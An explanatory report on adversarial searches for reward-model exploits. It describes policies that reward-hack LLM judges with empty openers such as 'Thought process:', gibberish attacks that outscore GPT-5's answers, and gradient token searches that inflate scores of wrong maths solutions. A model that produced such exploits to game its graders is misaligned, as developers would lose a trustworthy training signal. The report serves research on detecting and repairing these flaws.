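# Adversarial search for outputs that reward models overrate

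## What is an overrated output, and why search for one?

A reward model is a neural network that estimates the quality of an output, such as a chatbot's answer, and expresses it as a numerical score. Developers train it on judgements made by people or automated graders, then use its scores to train a second model, the policy, which writes the outputs. When the judgements come from people, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some outputs are overrated, meaning that their scores are far too high. Training pushes the policy towards these outputs just as it does towards good ones, so researchers try to find the overrated ones first.

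Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for overrated outputs in three highly ranked reward models and found a different weakness in each. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

Flaws in a reward can also affect released products. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The cause was a reward signal for the product's "Nerdy" personality, which happened to favour creature metaphors. "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, and the habit spread to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company removed the signal and filtered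 its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the root cause. The goblins were fairly harmless, but it is worrying that the flaw was discovered so late, through its effects on a released product.

In this report, an exploit is an output, or a kind of output, that a reward model scores highly even though its true quality is low. True quality means how good the output is by the standard the reward model was meant to capture. A probe is any deliberate search for exploits, and the attacker is the program or model that carries out the search.

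### How comparisons become a score

The raw material of most reward models is a pile of comparisons. A labeller reads a prompt x and two responses, and picks the better one. To turn such choices into a score r(x, y) for a single response y, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

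Two outputs with equal scores each have a predicted probability of one half of being preferred, and a larger gap makes the prediction more confident. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. They liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

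Training then minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the labelled pairs. This loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one, and it grows as the rejected response scores further above the chosen one.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a full-scale version, the one behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contract labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. The resulting reward models predicted the choices of these labellers 72.4 percent of the time, and those of labellers whose rankings were not used in training 69.6 percent of the time. The training labellers agreed with one another only 72.6 percent of the time, so there was little room to improve on the first figure.

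This training does not fully determine the score. The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of those scores leaves the loss unchanged, and a score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own. More seriously, the comparisons cover only responses that were sampled and shown to a labeller. In the InstructGPT work, most of these came from models that had so far been fine-tuned only on human demonstrations. For text unlike these responses, the score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

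### How the score shapes the policy

The policy starts as a copy of an existing language model, the reference policy. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives to response y, and p₀(y | x) for the reference policy's. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

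The second term is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) over the responses that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets how strongly the divergence is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and because the policy may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues say they include it because of over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a rising score still brings rising true quality.

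Text is discrete, so developers can't differentiate this objective through the written response. They use reinforcement learning instead. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The objective has an exact optimum, which is worth having because it makes plain what an error in the score does. Call it g:

g(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

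Here Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a proof in a few lines by solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective, which for each prompt becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(p ‖ g). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when p equals g, so g is the only best policy. Physicists know the same form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had it by the mid-2000s, and people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

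The score r is the sum of a response's true quality q and the reward model's error e. The optimum multiplies the response's probability by exp(q/β) and by exp(e/β), so a point of error counts as much as a point of quality. Overrating does more harm than underrating, though. An underrated response becomes rarer, and usually some other good response can take its place, whereas an overrated one becomes more common, so probes look for scores that are too high.

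### An exploit is a pair

A single reward score means nothing on its own, so the clearest definition of a successful attack compares two responses to the same prompt. Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as successful if the reward model scores response A above response B when B is actually better.

Suppose B is a sound answer that scores 1.2, and A merely repeats the question and scores 2.0. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the reward model predicts that a person would choose A 69% of the time. The training data contained nothing like this exploit, so training did not correct it. If labellers had compared this pair and picked B, the loss on it would have been 1.17, against 0.37 with the two scores swapped, and training would have pushed the scores towards the right order.

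A prediction of 0.69 becomes a more serious mistake once a policy trains on it. At the optimum, the policy's odds of A against B are the reference policy's odds times exp(0.8/β). Suppose the reference policy writes the sound answer a thousand times as often as the repeated question. With β = 1, the sound answer is still about 450 times as likely. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is nearly 3,000, and the repeated question becomes three times as likely as the sound answer.

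The pair definition is unreliable when A and B are almost the same, because the two rankings can then disagree by accident. Bukharin and colleagues ran into this problem in an experiment that used a second, larger reward model, the gold model, to measure true quality. Swapping words for synonyms, a standard attack on text classifiers, succeeded on 18.8 percent of test prompts by the pair definition. They then required the response to score above the average ordinary response on the reward model under attack and almost two standard deviations below the average ordinary response on the gold model. By that criterion, the synonym swaps succeeded on none of the prompts.

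Other studies define an overrated output differently. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, count as overrated any machine-generated gibberish that scores higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, start with mathematical reasoning they know to be wrong and measure how much its score can rise. Because these definitions differ, attack success rates from different papers are not comparable.

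Ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to whether a reward model has exploits. Zhang and colleagues mainly targeted a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.48 and the best gibberish an average of 43.78. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies odds of roughly 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish.

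### Why the search is hard

The task is to find, for a given prompt x, the response y with the highest r(x, y), subject to q(x, y) staying low. Maximizing r(x, y) and keeping q(x, y) low are both difficult.

Maximising the score is hard because text is discrete. It is much easier with images, because a network's output changes smoothly with the brightness of each pixel. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a one-step method that exploits this. The method computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to every pixel, keeps only the signs, and changes each pixel by a tiny amount in the direction of its sign. A language model instead reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and there is no token one percent of the way from "therefore" to "thus". Trying every string is also impossible, because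 a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different strings of 100 tokens.

Random sampling does not find overrated outputs either. When Zhang and colleagues gave their target reward model strings of random tokens, the average score was −3.42 and none scored higher than the GPT-5 answer. So text does not score highly just because it is unfamiliar. The high scores occur in particular regions of the output space, and a search needs some signal to guide it there.

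The other half, keeping true quality low, is hard because q is human judgement, which is slow and costly, and a search may need many thousands of verdicts. Image researchers avoid the problem by keeping the change so small that the picture obviously still shows the same thing. The failure of the synonym swaps suggests that this works badly for text, because a response close to a good one is usually still good. So each probe needs a substitute for q. Tiwari and colleagues begin with flawed reasoning, Zhang and colleagues garble the text so thoroughly that any reader would reject it, and Bukharin and colleagues look for responses that a second reward model scores very low. How far such substitutes can be trusted is a separate and important question.

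### What the attacker can see and what it may write

The two most useful distinctions between probes are how much access the attacker has to the reward model and whether it must write fluent text or can use any tokens. The attacker may have the model's internals, and therefore its gradients, or only the scores the model returns, or no access at all.

| The attacker sees | Fluent text | Any tokens |
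|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Edited answers, for instance with a false assumption slipped in | Gibberish built by hand |
| Scores only | A language model that learns to write overrated responses | A language model whose output passes through a scrambled vocabulary |
| Gradients | A single earlier attack on LLM judges | Optimised strings of tokens added to a flawed solution |

Tiwari and colleagues work in three of these cells, attacking process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. They edit solutions without consulting the reward model, use gradients to find token strings that raise the score of wrong solutions, and train a policy on the scores alone. Bukharin and colleagues' method belongs in the cell for scores and fluent text, though it also needs a second reward model's scores. Zhang and colleagues use only the target's scores to train an attacker with reinforcement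 learning. The attacker writes normal sentences, and a fixed table swaps every token for another. The hand-built gibberish and the only gradient attack in fluent text come from Zhang and colleagues' survey of earlier work, and both include attacks on LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to grade or compare outputs.

The value of a find depends on the search's position in the table. A search that uses gradients is stronger and shows how bad the reward model can get. But a policy in training gets only scores from the reward model, not gradients, and it starts from fluent text, so a probe under the same conditions is closer to what training might turn up. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made the related point that an attacker can feed the reward model any input, while an agent has to bring the input about in its environment.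 This is a real obstacle for a robot but a much weaker one for a language model, because the policy writes the response itself and could in principle write any string. The policy is held back because some strings are extremely improbable under the reference policy and the KL penalty discourages moving towards them. Zhang and colleagues switched the penalty off for their attacker.

### Where the idea came from

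Searches of this kind began with image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They found one for every sample they tried, usually too faint to see, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. They described these examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a picture rarely hits. When they added the examples to the training data, a small network's error on a test of handwritten digits fell below 1.2 percent, compared with 1.6 percent with ordinary regularisation. Goodfellow and colleagues' faster method let them do this throughout training, and one network's error rate on adversarial digits dropped from 89.4 to 17.9 percent.

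Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to rewards in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They argued that a learning system is already in an adversarial relation to its reward function, because the system will exploit any error that raises its reward, while the reward function is static and cannot respond. They proposed making the reward function an agent that looks for situations the system rates as high in reward but a human labels as low. They compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to spot them, and added that the checking agent would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks. They also suggested adversarial training for learned rewards, but warned that this would address only some kinds of reward hacking.

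Bukharin and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper did not implement the proposal, and they think that using a human labeller inside the search would have been expensive and difficult. Their system replaces the labeller with a second reward model, and as far as they know it was the first to attack reward models without relying on human knowledge of the domain. They acknowledge that the search will miss a response if every reward model in it overrates that response.

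## What does training a policy against a frozen reward model reveal?

The simplest way to find outputs that a reward model overrates is to train a policy against it for far longer than is useful and then read what the policy writes. This needs no specially built attacker, because training a policy is already a search for high-scoring outputs. If developers freeze the reward model, meaning that they don't update it during the run, the search can continue until it reaches outputs that the model overrates.

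### Sample, score, update, watch

At each training step, the algorithm compares the scores of several responses to the same prompt. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The next step then samples from the changed policy.

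Suppose an LLM judge gives a score of either 0 or 1, and the policy writes eight responses to a hard problem. Seven are failed attempts to solve it, and one is an exploit that scores 1 by luck. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the exploit's advantage is about 2.5. If seven of the eight responses score 1, each of them gets an advantage of only 0.35. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly while it is rare and the policy can't earn the reward by solving the problem. Once all eight responses use the exploit, the scores are equal, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing more from that prompt.

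None of these steps measures true quality. The score rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting the reward model's errors, so telling the two apart requires a separate measure, such as human ratings, a gold model, or a cruder sign like a sudden change in response length.

Best-of-n sampling searches without training. The reference policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Because every draw comes from the same unchanged policy, selection can multiply a response's probability by at most n. If the policy writes an exploit once in a billion responses, even 60,000 draws will almost certainly miss it. Reinforcement learning can go further because each update starts from the previous one, so a pattern that slightly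 raises the reward can become more common and lead to text that the original policy would practically never have written.

### How far score and quality separate

People had often seen policies over-optimise, but human labels cost too much for careful measurement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT work, so they could measure the gold score as often as they liked. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a policy against each one, in most runs without a KL penalty.

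The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller reward model went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted one formula to each method:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

A gold score of zero is the initial policy's average. Roughly, α sets how much the policy gains from optimisation, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The formulas imply that under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. So if the formulas hold that far out, enough optimisation leaves the policy worse than it was at the start.

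Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, without a theory that predicted them. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but it seems to hold outside the original experiment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies it to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

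Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise. In reinforcement learning, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while α hardly changed. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

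The KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would, but it didn't raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL is a poor way to compare how much two different methods have optimized.

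Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to outputs unlike the reward model's training data, where the link between score and quality weakens. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error in the reward model is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and quality has four times the variance of the noise. Choosing higher scores then favors lucky noise too, but on average 80 percent of each extra point is real quality, so quality keeps rising. A falling gold score is therefore a sign that the search has reached exploits like the one involving length.

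The averages don't show what those exploits are, and results on single prompts are much less regular. Gao and colleagues show the winning answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as n increases. With 10 samples, the winner was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the small reward model and 0.48 on the gold model. With 100 samples, the winner was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the small model and −0.34 on the gold model. With 30,000 samples, the winner was an answer about potholes, which scored 0.95 and 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole answer higher than the sponge, so it makes errors too.

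### A policy that wrote only "Thought process:"

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found one of the clearest exploits of an LLM judge by accident, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer questions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and replied yes or no. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.01.

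In a test on 5,000 other questions, 94 percent of the resulting policy's responses contained only the words "Thought Process:". Most of the rest were similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90 percent of these empty responses correct.

They then submitted each of ten such strings, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages, as the answer to every question in five test sets. The false-positive rate is the share of questions on which a judge marks the string correct. The instructions for the general-purpose models explicitly required a "no" for unclear or incomplete solutions.

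| Judge | Average false-positive rate (%) | Highest rate for one string on one test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier (trained as a judge) | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM (trained as a judge) | 1.1 | 11.5 |
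| Master-RM-32B (repaired) | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired) | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The averages combine very different acceptance rates for individual strings. On a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o accepted a blank space 36 percent of the time and a single comma 0.3 percent of the time.

Larger judges weren't consistently harder to fool. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models combined low false-positive rates with good judgement, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. They partly tested this by deleting the question from the judge's prompt. The 72-billion-parameter model's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero on the arithmetic problems, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent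 on open-ended reasoning questions, so the explanation is at best incomplete. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts was also unreliable, and raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average rate on the arithmetic problems from 12.8 to 87.6 percent.

Zhao and colleagues addressed the failure by training a judge on examples of it. They started from 160,000 graded responses that an earlier team had used to train Multi-sub RM. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it as incorrect. These sentences typically describe what the solution will do without solving any of the problem. Fine-tuning two Qwen models on the combined data produced the Master-RMs. None of the ten test strings appeared among the added examples, so the low rates aren't just memorisation.

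The table shows that most of the improvement comes from ordinary training as a judge, and the 20,000 added examples account for the rest. Multi-sub RM, which shares its starting model and the original 160,000 examples with Master-RM-7B, already had an average rate of 1.1 percent. The added examples gave a useful further gain, lowering the average to 0.1 percent and the worst case from 11.5 to 2.9 percent, while agreement with human graders stayed about the same. Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judges only on fixed inputs. They didn't train a new policy against them, which is how they had found the original problem.

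### Searching beyond fluent text

A language model might naturally write "Thought process:", but ordinary training has trouble reaching stranger text because it can only reinforce what the policy samples. Zhang and colleagues removed this restriction with their Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA), which alters the policy's response before it reaches the reward model.

A table replaces the ID of each token the attacker writes with another ID, and the reward model scores the resulting text. GRPO, run without a KL penalty, then uses the score to update the attacker's probabilities for the tokens it originally wrote. Because the table never changes, the attacker can gradually learn which tokens to write to get high-scoring text.

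Zhang and colleagues tried two tables. One randomly shuffles the vocabulary. The other, which they call identity mapping, leaves the token numbers unchanged, and they pair it with an attacker from a different model family. Token 5,000 stands for different text in Qwen's vocabulary than in Llama's, so decoding one model's token numbers with the other's tokenizer is enough to scramble the response.

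Training used 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and testing used 100 others, with eight responses to each. The targets were two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and the other on Qwen3-8B.

| Text | Llama-based: mean score | Llama-based: beats GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based: mean score | Qwen-based: beats GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
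| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, identity mapping | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, random shuffle | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt was to write a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's response repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with fragments of several languages. The Llama-based reward model scored this response 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63.

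Shuffling alone rarely produces high scores. Before training, shuffled responses had a mean score of −18.15 on the Llama-based model, well below that of random tokens, and only about 1 percent beat GPT-5's answer. The attacker found the high-scoring patterns by using the model's scores as feedback during training.

For the identity mapping against the Llama-based model, Zhang and colleagues cut the finished responses off at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the truncated versions. The shortest had negative scores, and the average was still only about 7 at 1,792 tokens, but it jumped above 30 at the full 2,048. Checking only the first few hundred tokens would therefore have missed the exploit. Short gibberish may still be able to score highly, because the attacker was scored only on whole responses and training gave it no reason to make shorter ones score well.

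### Why long training is an inefficient probe

TOMPA's scrambling nearly guarantees that a high-scoring response is bad. An ordinary policy is rewarded only for the score, and nothing pushes true quality down, so its high-scoring responses may be good. Often the easiest way to raise the score is to write a good answer and overdo some feature of it. Bukharin and colleagues used an over-optimised policy as a baseline for their own attack. The policy succeeded on only about 8 percent of training prompts, or 3 percent by their stricter criterion, because many of its responses were still good and merely had quirks such as excessive formatting.

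The other weakness is that a run tends to settle on the first exploit that pays. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems against seven LLM judges. They tracked 14 known exploits, including a lone opening brace and "Thought process:". Before each run, they calculated every exploit's exposure, which is the number of rewarded examples to expect per training step:

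exposure = responses per step × how often the policy writes the exploit × how often the judge accepts it

With 256 responses per step, an exploit that the policy writes 4 percent of the time and the judge accepts 60 percent of the time has an exposure of about 6 accepted responses per step. Another exploit that the policy writes only 0.3 percent of the time and the judge accepts 90 percent of the time has an exposure of about 0.7. Training is less likely to reveal the second exploit, even though it is the worse flaw in the judge.

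Exploits took over in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take over was the one with the highest exposure, but in only 6 was it the one the judge accepted most often. Each of these runs revealed only one or two of the 14 exploits. Once the policy writes the winning exploit almost every time, the others stop appearing in its samples, and any that did appear could gain only if the judge accepted it more often than the winner.

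Training can also fail to find exploits when the reward model is vulnerable to them. The original policy wrote any of the 14 exploits in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them by fine-tuning. In three control runs without planted exploits, they trained the policy against the most vulnerable judge for 300 steps, and no exploit became established. Because the exploits were planted and the study used a single small policy, it is uncertain how well the exposure rule would predict the results of a large training run.

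When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the exploit that had taken over the first time, a different exploit took over in each. This happened 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 steps later in the other. Listing a judge's flaws this way would take roughly one training run per flaw, with a new patch each time.

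## How do token-level attacks raise a reward model's score?

A token-level attack searches directly for tokens that raise the reward model's score. These tokens can make up a whole response or a short string added to one. The search doesn't use a policy, so it isn't limited to the exploits that a policy happens to write when trained against the reward model.

### Trying every token

The search can be exhaustive when the response is a single token. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score every token in each model's vocabulary as a response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

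On one small model, R-Gem-2B, the highest-scoring token was "LOVE", at 4.56. On another model from the same developer, "freedom" scored highest. Some tokens scored highly as both the best and the worst thing ever. "Depends" is a defensible answer to both questions, but it is harder to justify "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

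Christian and colleagues compared reward models' scores with human opinion on about 7,500 things, people and concepts, which visitors to a website had ranked by voting on pairs. One reward model scored "Sports bra" highest. The rank correlation between a reward model and the voters averaged only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Some of the disagreement may not be due to errors in the reward models, because the voters weren't a representative sample and saw pictures that the reward models weren't given.

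Unlike other probes, an exhaustive search is conclusive. On R-Gem-2B, no one-token response to that prompt scores above 4.56. But this result covers only one prompt and one-token responses, and exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as responses get longer. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token responses and 2 quadrillion three-token ones. At an assumed 10,000 responses per second, scoring the first set would take 19 days and the second about 6,600 years. Searching longer responses therefore requires a way to choose which candidates to score, and the natural one is to use the reward model's gradient.

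### Why gradients don't apply directly to text

A reward model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. Every later calculation is smooth, so an attacker with access to the model's internals can compute how the score changes as each embedding moves. But an embedding moved in the direction that raises the score fastest almost never matches another token's embedding, so the result no longer corresponds to any text.

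Tiwari and colleagues added one vector to the end of flawed mathematical solutions and let an optimiser move it anywhere in embedding space. This substantially raised the scores from Skywork-1.5B, a process reward model. When the addition had to be a real token, the average score rose only from 0.237 to 0.289. A policy can only output tokens, so the larger rise is not evidence of an exploit that training could produce.

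One common workaround uses gradients to pick candidate changes to real text. Another optimises blends of tokens and gradually forces each blend to become a single token.

### Shortlisting swaps with gradients

Greedy coordinate gradient search looks for a string e of fixed length that makes the score as high as possible:

maximise r(x, y + e)

Here y + e is the response y with the string e attached. If y is empty, the string is the whole response. To find a string that works on many prompts, the attacker maximises the average score over them.

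A string of 100 tokens can be changed in 12.8 million ways by swapping one token for another from a vocabulary of 128,000. Scoring them all at every step would be far too slow, but one gradient calculation gives a rough estimate for every swap. Write E(v) for the embedding of token v and G for the gradient of the score at some position. Replacing token t with token v at that position should change the score by about

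(E(v) − E(t)) · G

This estimate treats the score as a straight line between two embeddings that may be far apart, so it is often wrong. The algorithm therefore uses it only to draw up a shortlist:

1. Start with any string of the chosen length, such as a row of x's.
2. Compute the gradient at each position and shortlist the tokens with the best estimates.
3. Build a batch of new strings, each with one shortlisted swap.
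4. Run the reward model on the batch and keep the string with the highest real score.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the score stops rising or the budget runs out.

The search makes its final choice using real scores, so the gradient doesn't have to be accurate. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) uses this in attacks on ordinary language models, replacing the computed gradient with a predicted one and leaving the rest of the search unchanged.

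The method was originally a way to find prompt suffixes that make chatbots comply with harmful requests. Christian and colleagues adapted it to R-Gem-2B. For the "greatest thing" prompt, it found "\*\* LIFE.", which scored 9.45, and "\*\* LOVE \*\*", which scored 9.05. Double asterisks mark bold text in Markdown, so this reward model seems to overrate formatting. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap between "\*\* LOVE \*\*" and plain "LOVE" implies odds of about 90 to one that a person would prefer the version with asterisks.

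Christian and colleagues then removed "in one word" from a similar prompt about the best thing ever and ran the search for a longer response. Starting from a row of x's, the search found a response that scored 9.68, "Ultimate answer & undervalued: \*\* authentic Love.\*\* Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" For the worst thing ever, one high-scoring response ended with "This famous response WINS!" Many of the highest-scoring responses were ungrammatical, and they think this is probably a difference between what a reward model scores highly and what a fine-tuned policy writes.

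The search is local, so its result depends on where it starts. When it started from a sensible sentence about the best thing being subjective, it ended with different text and a score of 9.34. It can also get stuck when a better string is two swaps away and neither swap helps alone. On strings of two to five tokens, the original algorithm tended to loop, so Christian and colleagues needed a modified version. The search can therefore find a high-scoring string but, unlike the exhaustive search, can't show that nothing scores higher. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) nevertheless used an accelerated version to study how extreme a reward model's scores can become.

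### Blending tokens and then separating them

Gumbel-softmax relaxation lets each position hold a mixture of tokens during the search. The attacker keeps an adjustable number a(i, v) for every position i and token v, and converts the numbers at each position into probabilities. At each position, the reward model receives the average of all token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. The averages change smoothly with the numbers, so ordinary gradient methods can adjust every position at once.

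The "Gumbel" part is random noise added to the numbers before the conversion:

p(i, v) = exp((a(i, v) + noise) / T) / the sum of the same expression over all tokens

The noise is distributed so that each token receives the largest noisy number with exactly the probability it had without the noise. Each step therefore resembles a random draw of real tokens. Lowering the temperature T makes the resemblance closer by putting more of the weight on one token.

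Without further pressure, the optimiser could settle on a blend that scores well but corresponds to no text. Tiwari and colleagues prevent this with an entropy penalty. Their objective is

maximise the average score of the flawed solutions with e added − λ · H

where H = −Σ p(i, v) log p(i, v), summed over all positions and tokens. H is zero when every position has put all its probability on one token, and it is largest when all tokens are equally likely. The whole procedure is:

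1. Give every token at every position a starting number.
2. Add the noise and convert the numbers to probabilities.
3. Feed the blended embeddings to the reward model and compute the gradient of the objective.
4. Adjust the numbers to raise the objective.
5. Repeat while increasing λ, then take the most probable token at each position and score the resulting text.

Tiwari and colleagues ran 1,000 steps and raised λ from 0.0001 to 0.1. With a vocabulary of 128,000, 100 positions that weight every token equally have a total entropy of about 1,180. The penalty for this would be 0.12 at the start and 118 at the end, while the reward can never exceed 1. The search can therefore explore blends of tokens with little penalty early on, but by the end it has to settle on a single token at each position.

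Unlike greedy coordinate gradient search, this method can change the whole string in one step, and it needs fewer scores from the reward model. Its weakness is that the score may fall at the end, when single tokens replace the blends. Greedy search avoids this problem because it works with real text throughout.

### What 100 tokens did to flawed solutions

Tiwari and colleagues used the second method to attack three process reward models. They optimised a single string across eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and then added it to eight flawed solutions to the 2025 problems. The table gives the average scores.

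| Reward model and problems | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B, training | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork-1.5B, held out | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B, training | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Skywork-7B, held out | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B, training | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |
| Qwen-7B, held out | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

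The result for Skywork-1.5B is convincing even though it comes from only eight solutions. Scores can't exceed 1, so an average of 0.924 means that each solution scored at least 0.39. The string therefore worked to some extent on all of them, although it wasn't fitted to them. Arbitrary added text doesn't have this effect, since the average was only 0.11 at the start of the optimisation. The successful strings consisted mostly of formatting tokens and connectors such as "Therefore" and "Thus", which suggests that the reward model rewards text that looks like a mathematical conclusion.

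The attack barely changed Skywork-7B's score. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the model's size gives it some protection, which is possible, but they compared only two sizes and report a single random seed. The search also did slightly worse with 100 tokens than with 50, although the longer string gave it more freedom. This looks more like a weakness in the search than a limit of the reward model.

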